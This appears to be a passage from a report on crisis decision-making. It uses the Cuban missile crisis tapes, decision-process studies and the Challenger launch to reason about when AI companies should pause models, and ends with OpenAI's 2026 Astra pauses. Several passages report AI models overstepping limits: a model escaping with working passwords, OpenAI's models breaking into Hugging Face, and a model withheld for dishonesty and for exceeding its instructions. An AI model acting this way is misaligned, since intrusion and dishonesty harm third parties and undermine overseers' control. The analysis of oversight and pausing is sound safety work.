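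A naval blockade would avoid these problems but would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued on 20 October that a blockade would upset allies least and avoid a sudden attack that might provoke the Soviet Union and escalate to general war. He listed serious political trouble at home among the drawbacks. Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade, but he chose it anyway and kept an air strike in reserve. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told his colleagues that evening that it had not been one of their better days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*.

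The next day Kennedy asked the head of Tactical Air Command how much a large strike would achieve. Morgan reports that the general expected to destroy 90 to 95% of the missiles. Even if the Americans had found all 36 medium-range missiles in Cuba, about two to four would have survived, each with a one-megaton warhead. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October.

Kennedy had kept the crisis secret for six days, partly by sticking to his ordinary schedule. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) describes a campaign trip to Connecticut on 17 October and a cabinet meeting on the budget the next morning. Secrecy gave his advisers time to change their minds before anyone outside had taken a position. On 19 October they split into groups, which drafted plans for a blockade and an air strike and criticised each other's work. Kennedy said that December that he would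 probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

The group's part in making the decision is less clear. According to History News Network, Kennedy told the Chiefs about the blockade on 19 October rather than consulting them. Yet Taylor said three advisers cast the decisive votes a day later. Both accounts could be accurate, because ExComm could not bind the president, and advisers who knew which way he was leaning could adjust their arguments to match.

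### Robert Kennedy's version and the tapes

For decades most people knew these meetings through *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969, the year after his assassination. It describes an open debate among equals in which he helped persuade the group against bombing. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, helped put the memoir together, and that its heroic picture of Robert Kennedy still influences historians.

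Sheldon Stern, then historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he calls the memoir's account of the meetings largely fictional. For example, a biographer quoted Robert Kennedy's warning on 16 October that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people" as proof that he opposed force from the start. On the tape, Kennedy gives this warning while arguing that bombing is too weak and that the United States should invade.

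| Claim in *Thirteen Days* | What Stern found |
|---|---|
| Robert Kennedy supported a blockade | He was still pressing for an invasion after 18 October |
| McNamara was the blockade's strongest advocate by Wednesday 17 October | McNamara went on calling for a full invasion |
| Members spoke as equals, without a chairman, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk was often absent | Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings |
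| The morality of a surprise attack took more time in the first five days than any other subject | Robert Kennedy did raise it, but it did not dominate |
| The president had already ordered American missiles out of Turkey | He had discussed removing them but had let their deployment continue |

Stern may overstate his case about McNamara. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 18* supports Stern for that date, when McNamara thought new intelligence called for an invasion. But two days later McNamara presented the case for a blockade, in the meeting that Kennedy did not tape. The memoir puts McNamara's change of mind too early and makes it too tidy, but someone who relied on the tapes alone could miss it.

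The ExComm tapes limit how far we can rely on Janis's account of good decision-making. Janis treated ExComm as a group that had escaped groupthink, but he wrote before historians could hear the tapes and relied on memoirs and interviews. Kennedy did stay away from several meetings, and members did change their positions, both of which Janis admired. But the tapes don't support the picture of a group without rank calmly comparing every option.

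### How the group talked past the worst case

Gibson studied the tapes to see how people handled an alarming possibility once someone had raised it. According to Steyer and Laroche's (2013) *Book review* of his *Talk at the Brink*, he narrowed more than 20 hours of recordings to about five, covering three decisions, and retranscribed them in detail. He treated the discussions as competing stories about the future. No one could know in advance which story was right, and a story seemed convincing if each step followed plausibly from the last.

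At first, every response to the missiles in Cuba that Kennedy and his advisers discussed seemed likely to end badly. On 16 October 1962, McNamara said that any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because afterwards nobody could promise to destroy them before the Soviets launched some. This was a serious problem for a blockade. If it failed, the next step would be an air strike, by then probably against missiles that were ready to fire. Gibson (2011) argues in *Avoiding catastrophe* that Kennedy could accept the blockade because this danger dropped out of the discussion. Participants left it out, stopped themselves from mentioning it or described it vaguely. When someone did raise it, others interrupted or failed to respond.

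On 18 October, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that he preferred a blockade. Kennedy asked what they would do about the weapons already in Cuba. Thompson suggested demanding that the Soviets dismantle them and keeping watch, and added that "if they are armed, we would then take them out." McNamara had warned about that kind of attack two days earlier. Thompson conceded that his plan would probably lead to the same thing in the end, but thought it carried much less danger of a big war. His answer sounded fairly reassuring, but he didn't explain what would happen if the Soviets fired one of the armed missiles first.

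The danger remained. That day, McNamara told Taylor privately that an operational missile in Cuba would change his outlook, because the United States "would have to go nuclear", according to the Office of the Historian.

Gibson's argument has two weaknesses. People also leave things unsaid because everyone already knows them, and someone listening to a tape cannot tell this from avoidance. And on 20 October, just before choosing the blockade, Kennedy mentioned that more missiles would become operational, so the group had not completely suppressed discussion of the danger. But a blockade that began while the missiles were unfinished would obviously give the Soviets time to finish them, and by 27 October the CIA believed that at least five of the six medium-range sites were operational. If Khrushchev had refused to back down, Kennedy would have faced the choice his advisers had not addressed.

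In Gibson's second, less dramatic case, the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* reached the blockade on 25 October and the Americans let it through. Steyer and Laroche explain that, in Gibson's reading, the advisers had never agreed on what the blockade was supposed to achieve, and the ships kept moving while they talked. Delay therefore became a decision to let ships pass, which later accounts presented as deliberate restraint. Similarly, executives who are still debating whether to pause a training run have in effect decided to continue it.

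### Kennedy against his advisers

On the evening of 26 October, Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second offer, which also required the Americans to remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Many advisers wanted to ignore the second offer and accept the first. Kennedy disagreed, as History News Network's *October 27, 1962* recounts. He said the Jupiters had little military use and any rational person would think the exchange "a very fair trade". He was annoyed to learn that nobody had approached the Turkish government, although he had been talking about the idea for a week.

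That afternoon the group learned that a Soviet missile had destroyed a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Taylor reminded Kennedy that he had agreed days earlier to retaliate immediately if this happened. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, thought a Russian crew could not have fired by accident. Officers in Cuba who expected an American invasion had fired deliberately, against Khrushchev's instructions. Kennedy did not order retaliation and returned to the subject of Turkey.

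At 7:45 p.m. Kennedy adjourned the meeting and asked a few close advisers to stay. They agreed that the formal reply would mention only the promise not to invade. Robert Kennedy would separately assure the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, as long as the Soviets kept this secret. Khrushchev accepted the next morning. The rest of ExComm did not know about the assurance. The public did not find out for about 25 years, and until then the crisis looked like stronger evidence for standing firm than it was.

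Historians differ on whether Kennedy overruled his advisers. Stern emphasises that he resisted nearly unanimous pressure to turn down the trade. Steyer and Laroche summarise Gibson as arguing that Kennedy gave way on the formal reply and then hedged in private. On either account, a binding vote by his advisers would have ruled out the trade. Kennedy was the main dissenter on 27 October, whereas groupthink researchers mostly warn about leaders who silence dissent. He prevailed partly by leaving most of the group out of the final decision, a method a chief executive could also use to push through a reckless launch.

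### What the White House did not know

ExComm assumed that the long-range missiles in Cuba had nuclear warheads. It did not know that the Soviets had also sent 104 warheads for shorter-range weapons, for use against an invading army. American officials learned this only in 1992, when a Soviet general revealed it at a conference in Havana. Morgan notes that on 26 October the director of the CIA, John McCone, showed Kennedy a photograph of a short-range rocket and said it might carry a nuclear warhead. Nobody followed this up, even though the Joint Chiefs were recommending an invasion.

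The CIA had also failed to use its own files. In September it advised that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be unlike anything the Soviet Union had done before. But a CIA report from January 1961 had described a secret deployment to East Germany in 1959. The people who wrote the September estimate had apparently not seen that report, and nobody seems to have mentioned the deployment during the crisis.

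Morgan thinks an American invasion would probably have led to nuclear war in Cuba. Soviet troops had placed nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could physically have launched one. But Moscow had kept the right to authorise the use of such weapons, and Kennedy might not have invaded. On the evening of 27 October he asked McNamara to delay calling up ships for the landing because he was trying to reach a settlement.

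At sea, the important decision may have belonged to three or four people. American destroyers were using small explosive charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but there is no evidence that it reached the submarine captains. The Americans did not know that each submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October the submarine B-59 ran out of battery power and surfaced among the destroyers, its crew fainting from heat and bad air. An American aircraft fired warning shots. According to Morgan, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack and shouted that he was going below to launch the nuclear torpedo. A crewman carrying signalling equipment happened to block the ladder, which gave Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, time to persuade Savitsky that the Americans were only signalling.

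The popular version comes from Vadim Orlov, a communications officer on board. He recalled that Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo while B-59 was still underwater, and calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and another officer. Both versions rest on memories recorded decades later, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. Morgan judges that the danger was somewhat lower than historians used to think. Still, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have intervened in time, because neither knew what was happening on the submarine.

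### Able Archer and the war games

A shorter record from 1983 also concerns an officer well below the top of the chain of command. That November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, received reports that Soviet air units in East Germany had gone on higher alert. His commander asked whether American forces should also raise their alert level. Perroots advised against doing so because the evidence did not yet justify it, and the exercise ended without incident.

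A presidential advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and concluded that the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear a surprise attack. Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned later. More information might have led to a worse decision, since he might have raised the alert and frightened the Soviets further. The historian Simon Miles has argued that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent. If Miles is right, Perroots still gave sensible advice, but a mistake would have been less dangerous.

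In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly used declassified records of 26 war games that American officers, diplomats and officials played between 1958 and 1972. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and the reasons they gave included fear of retaliation, doubts about military usefulness and concern for their country's reputation. This suggests that restraint did not depend on Kennedy being in charge. But players in a game know that nobody will die and that their colleagues are watching, which may make them bolder or more careful than they would be in a real crisis.

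### Luck and skill

Kennedy deserves credit for preferring a first step that he could follow with others, repeatedly asking what Khrushchev wanted, and not bombing in response to the loss of the U-2. Khrushchev deserves credit for accepting the deal. But neither leader controlled the missile crew in Cuba or the officers on B-59, and their skill in ending the crisis doesn't excuse the misjudgements that started it. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser 2025) points out that the two governments had come to the brink for relatively minor strategic and political gains.

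One peaceful ending is weak evidence that a group decided well. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis has a 5% chance of ending in war if leaders handle it well and a 30% chance if they handle it badly. Someone who thought good and bad handling were equally likely in 1962, and then learned that the crisis ended peacefully, should believe there is a 58% chance that the leaders handled it well, only slightly above the 50% they started with. The tapes are useful mainly because they record how the group reasoned, which can't be learned from the outcome. Other researchers have coded many crises statistically to look for a link between how leaders reasoned and how the crises ended.

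### How far the analogy with AI companies goes

In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could bargain with Khrushchev, who also wanted to avoid war, and the two leaders could end most of the danger by agreeing on terms. A company whose model has escaped with working passwords has no comparable leader to bargain with. Rival companies are closer to Khrushchev's position than the model is, but there are several of them, they may not know about the crisis, and any of them can keep developing AI after the company stops.

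The personal risks in 1962 also differed from those AI executives face. Kennedy had selfish reasons to look tough, with congressional elections two weeks away, but a nuclear war would probably have killed him, his family and many of his voters. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. AI executives can profit from releasing a model while most of the harm falls on strangers. This is probably the most serious weakness in the analogy, because much of the restraint in 1962 came from leaders' fear of a disaster that would reach them too. Executives who believe that AI could cause human extinction may feel a similar fear, but a stolen database or a hacked hospital would not threaten them personally.

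The form of the harm is also less certain in an AI crisis. Photographic analysts could count launchers, and everyone in ExComm knew what a one-megaton warhead would do to a city. An AI company's staff may disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability, let alone what someone would do with it. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to an incident already under way than to a dispute over a test result.

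Secrecy also carries different risks in an AI crisis. It gave Kennedy six days to think while the Soviets did not know he had found the missiles. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face needed to know immediately so that it could cancel its passwords. A company can take its time over a capability no one has used yet, but staying quiet for six days during a break-in would mostly help the intruder.

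For AI companies, Kennedy's refusal to retaliate for the U-2 supports keeping commitments made before a crisis more than it supports abandoning them. Kennedy's earlier commitment would have escalated the crisis, so he gained time by breaking it. A promise to pause when a model crosses a capability threshold already gains time, which a company would lose by breaking the promise.

Nuclear standoffs and AI safety crises are most alike below the top leadership. A missile crew in Cuba, the officers of B-59 and Perroots in Germany all had to act on incomplete information, as did OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June 2026, when they advised that a hacking test did not need to stop. Arkhipov could argue with his captain because he was chief of staff of the flotilla and happened to be travelling on B-59. He was not aboard any of the other three submarines, which also carried nuclear torpedoes.

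## Whether a better process leads to a better outcome

A group of executives can make the best choice on the evidence it has and still fail because a rival or an intruder does something unexpected. It can also decide carelessly, release a dangerous model, and avoid harm because nobody happens to misuse it. Most advice on how to run a crisis meeting is based on the assumption that careful groups get better results. If luck and circumstances decide most crises, executives would gain little by spending scarce hours on better procedure.

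A single crisis cannot show whether a better process leads to a better outcome, so researchers have compared many. They score each group's decision process and the outcome separately, then check whether the two scores are correlated.

### Nineteen American crises

*Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. It used published accounts to look for seven defects that Janis and Leon Mann had listed ten years earlier, such as considering too few options or making no contingency plans. These defects concern how a group handles information, whereas the eight symptoms of groupthink mostly concern what members believe and how they treat each other.

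Outside experts then rated each crisis for its effect on vital American interests and on international conflict. Esser notes that process and outcome were scored independently, which should have made it harder for a judgement of one to influence the other.

Crises with more defects in the decision process tended to turn out worse for the United States and to increase international conflict. The correlation was roughly 0.6 for each outcome, so the number of defects could statistically account for about a third of the variation in results. That is a large share, given that every result also depended on what a foreign government did. But with only 19 crises, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, even if the crises were independent of each other.

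The study tests only one link in Janis's theory, between a poor process and a poor result. It does not show that a desire for agreement caused the poor process, since a group may also search badly for information because it is rushed or inexperienced. The cause might not matter to someone designing a company's procedures, because if missing contingency plans lead to bad results, the company should make those plans regardless of why people neglect them.

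### The dispute over the missile crisis

In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), David Welch, then at Harvard, returned to the study's best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that new evidence made the sources for that case look incomplete, and he questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process.

The complaint about sources is convincing. Many older accounts relied on participants' memories, which the tapes have shown can be unreliable. In 1987, for instance, Robert McNamara and Douglas Dillon, the former treasury secretary, recalled that a clear majority of ExComm had favoured military action by 27 October. Welch and Blight could not tell from that day's transcript who would have been in that majority. Other participants remembered growing rancour, but the transcript contains no sign that anyone lost their temper.

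The criteria are a problem too, because much of the evidence now available supports more than one score.

| Defect | Evidence for it in 1962 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | The group settled on a military response almost at once | It compared air strikes, an invasion and a blockade |
| Unclear objectives | Members never agreed on what the blockade was supposed to achieve | Everyone wanted the missiles out of Cuba |
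| Neglect of the preferred option's risks | Members avoided discussing an attack on missiles that were ready to fire | Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade |
| Failure to reconsider rejected options | None obvious | Kennedy kept an air strike in reserve |
| Poor search for information | Nobody followed up the CIA director's remark about short-range nuclear rockets | Kennedy asked the air force how many missiles a strike would destroy |
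| Biased use of information | None obvious | McNamara changed his view on 18 October after new intelligence arrived |
| No contingency plans | Welch and Blight found none in the transcript for 27 October | Kennedy may have arranged a fallback in private |

Coders could count between zero and five defects here, depending on how strict they are. The score also depends on where the decision begins. According to Esser, Clark McCauley divided the crisis into two decisions, a hasty agreement that the United States needed a tough military response and then a careful choice of which response. McCauley classified only the first as groupthink.

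It is also unclear whose process a coder should score. Dean Rusk revealed the private fallback in the table in 1987, when he said that Kennedy had prepared a way for the UN secretary-general to propose the missile trade publicly if the secret offer failed. ExComm did not know about it. Welch and Blight thought the group had largely avoided groupthink on 27 October, but added that this may have made little difference if the president was making the key decisions with one or two advisers. A study of AI companies would have the same difficulty if a chief executive consulted a committee and then made the decision on the phone.

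Scoring the outcome is no easier. Experts who rated the Cuban missile crisis in the 1980s may not have known the full terms of the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey. The two outcome ratings can also differ, because a president might protect American interests in a way that makes a wider conflict more likely.

*Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1989) is a reply to Welch in the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Whoever was right about the missile crisis, it was only one of 19 cases. Suppose it had originally scored 1.5 standard deviations better than average on both process and outcome. Leaving it out would lower a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.54. Changing its process score to 1.5 standard deviations worse than average would lower the correlation to about 0.37, which could easily be due to chance with so few cases.

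Welch therefore did not overturn the main finding, but the critique should lower confidence in it. If new records can change the best-documented case this much, the scores for the other 18 are presumably even less reliable. Correcting them could either strengthen or weaken the correlation.

### Later crises and other governments

Schafer and Crichlow (1996) studied the same 19 crises and linked errors in handling information to biased leadership and unmethodical procedures, both of which were in place before the crisis began. Errors were also more common in groups that had an inflated view of themselves, were closed-minded or pressed members to agree. These links are less informative, because a closed-minded group handles information badly almost by definition.

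A second study used new cases, so it is a better check on the original result. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 from case studies, and surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the outcomes. They considered the situation (such as stress and shortage of time), the group's structure and how it processed information. Both structure and information processing were significantly related to national interests and to the level of conflict. The situation made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well groups processed information.

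The result on stress is surprising given the experiments on threat and time pressure. It may reflect the sample, since presidents and their advisers are used to pressure and most of these decisions were probably stressful to some degree. It is also hard to judge from a historian's book how frightened or tired somebody was. Still, the finding is some reassurance that a group with good habits can keep them in a crisis.

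*Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2010) extended the work to 39 cases under nine administrations. It argued that the staffing of key offices and the structure of the central decision-making bodies set an administration's course before any issue comes up. It also linked the quality of a leader's decisions to the leader's psychology. Fulton's review, *Group Thinking* (2010), found the book's title misleading but praised the exhaustive statistical analysis.

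A leader's character may explain part of the correlation between good process and good outcomes. A curious and cautious president may hold better meetings and also start fewer unnecessary conflicts. The meetings would then appear to produce results that came from the president's caution, and a reckless president who copied the same procedures would gain less than the correlation suggests.

Leaders also choose their procedures for political reasons. *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost, 2024) uses data from many countries to study why governments start conflicts they go on to lose. Jost argues that leaders get better information when their advisory bodies are inclusive and information flows openly. But these arrangements also give officials more power to punish the leader, so leaders who feel insecure often avoid them and misjudge their chances. Mastro, in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign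 Policy Decision-Making*, reads Jost as saying that these institutions explain misjudgements better than a leader's personality does. That view puts less weight on the individual than Schafer and Crichlow do.

A chief executive could face a similar trade-off. Safety staff who attend every important meeting will give better-informed advice, but they will also know more that could embarrass the chief executive in front of the board or the press.

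### How difficulty alone could produce the correlation

Good process and good outcomes would be correlated even if process had no effect, because some crises are easier than others. When the evidence is clear and there is plenty of time, a group can hold orderly meetings and compare its options, and the crisis will probably end well whatever the group does. When reports conflict and every option is bad, the meetings become chaotic and the result is often poor.

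The table below shows how this could happen, using invented numbers for 100 crises, half of them easy and half hard. Easy crises end well 80% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, regardless of how the group decides.

| | Careful process | Careless process |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crises that ended well | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Hard crises that ended well | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
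| All crises that ended well | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

In this table, a careful process has no effect on the chance of success. The bottom row shows a 70% success rate for careful groups and 40% for the others, but only because the careful groups mostly had easy crises. Statisticians call this confounding. It can also make a careful process look less useful than it is, if leaders take more care when a crisis looks especially dangerous.

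The correlation between process and outcome in this table is 0.3. For difficulty alone to produce the 0.6 that Herek and colleagues found, it would need a correlation of about 0.77 with both process and outcome, which seems too high. Schafer and Crichlow also found that stress and time constraints barely mattered, which counts slightly against this explanation. But a crisis can be hard in other ways. The opponent may be stubborn, or there may be no good option.

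Hindsight could explain some of the remaining link between process and outcome. The people who scored the process relied on books whose writers knew how each crisis had ended. Experts rated the outcomes separately, but that can't remove a bias already in the books. The archival test of groupthink and Schafer and Crichlow's later cases have the same weakness.

The 19 crises are also weaker evidence than 19 independent cases would be. Only five presidents held office during them, and each kept many of the same advisers and habits from one crisis to the next. A president who was good at diplomacy, or who happened to face easier opponents, could therefore affect the outcomes of several crises.

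These problems make the size of the effect very uncertain, but they do not make it likely that process is irrelevant. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups did far better when every member had all the facts. Researchers assigned the groups at random and knew which answer was right, so neither difficulty nor hindsight can explain that result. A good process also takes fairly little time. If two more hours of discussion cut the risk of a serious accident from 5% to 4%, most companies should accept the delay, provided they have already contained any damage in progress.

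### Evidence from companies

Business researchers have many more decisions to study than historians of nuclear crises do. Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies over time. They measured procedural rationality, meaning how far managers collected relevant information and relied on analysing it when they chose. They also measured political behaviour, such as using power or pursuing a hidden agenda. They counted a decision as effective if it achieved what management had wanted.

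Dean and Sharfman found that managers who gathered and analysed information made more effective decisions, and those who behaved politically made less effective ones. They adjusted for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision. This partly solves the problem in the invented table, because growth in the market is no longer credited to the decision. The adjustments cannot remove every difference between the decisions, and managers who are proud of a decision may give too flattering an account of how they made it.

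An earlier study, *Procedural Rationality in the Strategic Decision-Making Process* (Dean and Sharfman, 1993), shows why such differences matter. It drew on interviews with several people about each of 57 decisions, also in 24 companies. The rationality of the process depended partly on competitive threat, how much control managers thought outsiders had over the company, and how uncertain the issue was. All three could also affect how a decision turns out.

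Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) found the same pattern in 103 high-technology alliances between companies, where procedural rationality was important for performance. However, they collected their data at a single point in time, so success may have made it easier for managers to decide calmly, or led them to remember having done so.

The companies in these studies resemble AI companies more than the White House does, but the studies' measure of success is a poor fit for a safety crisis. Dean and Sharfman define a decision as effective if it achieves what the executives wanted. If they wanted to launch a model on time and did, the decision was effective, even if the model later helps someone attack a hospital. The result therefore supports careful analysis in a safety crisis only if the executives' objectives include avoiding harm to outsiders.

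A decision to pause is especially hard to judge. If a company holds back a model and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the pause prevented a disaster or only delayed the release by several weeks. Competition also makes it harder to tell whether a hasty process caused a bad outcome, because a rival's launch may both rush a group's decision and leave it with worse options.

AI companies could produce better evidence from their own smaller incidents. Before anyone knows the outcome, a staff member could write down which options the group considered and what it expected to happen. An outsider who doesn't know how the incident ended could then score the decision. A company would need about 85 such decisions for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and outcomes. A large company may well make that many decisions about alerts and worrying test results in a year, though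 none has had 85 safety crises. Companies could also randomly assign groups to different procedures in drills, as researchers have done with checklists for medical emergencies.

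## Deciding whether to stop, delay or go on

A decision group eventually has to weigh the harm a pause might prevent against the losses it would cause. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead causes serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *s* the share of it that a pause would prevent, and *C* the loss from the delay. The basic rule is to pause when *p* × *H* × *s* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a company is about to release a model and thinks there is a 2% chance that criminals will use it in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Two more weeks of work on the safeguards would prevent a quarter of the expected harm and cost $30 million in lost sales. The delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm (0.02 × $10 billion × 0.25), which is more than it would cost, so the company should delay. Delaying makes sense whenever the probability of an attack is above 1.2%, which is the cost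 of the delay (*C*) divided by the damage from an attack (*H*) times the share of harm prevented (*s*). Executives who disagree about whether the probability is 2% or 5% can therefore still agree to delay.

Leaders arguing about how dangerous the model is can easily forget to ask how much a pause would help. If the extra work prevented only a tenth of the harm, the pause would be worth $20 million and the company should release on time. A company that waits two weeks and then releases the same model with the same safeguards has mostly postponed the harm.

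### What the rule leaves out

Most of the damage from such an attack would fall on people outside the company. If executives expect the company to bear only 5% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, the pause is worth $2.5 million to them rather than $50 million. They would then release the model unless they thought the probability of an attack was above 24%. Even executives who aren't callous could decide this way, because the company's accounts include its lost sales but not the losses of strangers.

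The rule also treats the choice as final, though a company that waits can still release the model later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option is irreversible and better information may arrive, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who cares only about average results.

That information can justify a delay that would otherwise be pointless. Suppose the company has no way to improve its safeguards, so the rule favours immediate release. A further test would take a week and cost $15 million. It would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If the test flagged the model, the company would hold it back long enough to remove the danger, at a cost of $120 million. On average, the test would prevent $160 million of harm and cost about $23 million, including the occasional long delay. But it would be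 worthless if the executives meant to release the model whatever the result.

All these figures are invented, and a real company might not know the probability of harm to within a factor of ten. When the estimates are that uncertain, the decision often depends on what the company does by default if nobody can prove their case.

### The *Challenger* teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 engineers and managers at three sites discussed by telephone whether NASA should launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, was worried about the cold. Its engineers expected the rubber seals in the boosters to be at about 29°F (−2°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had leaked past the seals on that flight than on any other. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued that cold rubber would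 seal too slowly, and Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F.

The engineers' evidence had gaps. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and they could not calculate how much the cold increased the risk. They left most of the flights without seal damage out of their comparison, which hid their strongest evidence. All four flights with seals below 65°F had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

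In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data available before the Challenger launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. NASA later spent about $1.7 billion on a replacement shuttle, so cutting the risk by 11 percentage points would have been worth about $190 million, not counting the lives of the seven people on board. Waiting a few days for warmer weather would almost certainly have cost far less.

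Nobody on the call had that estimate. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's general manager, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason polled only the four managers, and Thiokol returned to the call with a recommendation to launch.

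When NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

Boisjoly later testified that contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. The engineers' evidence could not prove either claim to that standard, so the shuttle flew when the normal burden of proof would have kept it on the ground.

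Some psychologists have interpreted the meeting as groupthink. In 1989 James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the official accident report and found roughly twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it. Diane Vaughan rejected that reading in her history of the launch, pointing out that many of the people on the call hardly knew each other and that the engineers had argued openly for hours. She thought Mulloy and Hardy were attacking a contractor's data and insisting on numbers, as NASA reviewers always did. This habit usually made launches safer, because contractors were usually arguing that it was safe to fly, but it worked against caution when Thiokol argued for a delay.

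Vaughan's explanation fits the evidence better, although the pressure on Lund and the silence at the end resemble Janis's symptoms. A devil's advocate would have added little to a meeting in which real opponents had already lost the argument. A rule against launching on inconclusive evidence would have changed the decision. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for alarms from its monitors. Staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

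### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's first decision about Astra also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability. It based this on a few days of test results and expert judgement. OpenAI's staff had incomplete evidence, as Thiokol's engineers did, but this time the company treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution.

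| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Late July onwards | Stopped some research work immediately, and halted some training for two weeks | Its systems needed better isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week halt and kept its largest training run on hold | It wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended |
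| 28 August | Restarted the large run | The new requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and was safe enough to release | Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities | It judged that the safeguards were sufficient |
| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models | It wanted additional safeguards first |
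| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions |

The August pause on Astra was partial, since work that already met the new security rules continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff were moving the remaining work to more secure systems, starting with safety research. A complete halt would have stopped the tests that could show whether the model was dangerous, so a partial pause was reasonable if the new controls worked. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures.

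Fortune (2026) described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, and linked it to the company's promise to halt work on a Critical model that lacked adequate safeguards. But on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. When it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. As far as the public record shows, the promise never forced a complete halt. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it had to. But if a company can wait until its safeguards are ready before confirming that a model has crossed a threshold, such a promise will rarely require it to stop.

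The Hugging Face incident probably caused more of the delay than the threshold did. OpenAI told Fortune in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, but two weeks later a spokesperson explained Astra's late release by saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's announcement of 1 September also dates the two-week halt to the incident. If OpenAI stopped because its models had already broken into someone else's systems, the delay does not show that it would stop because of a test result alone.

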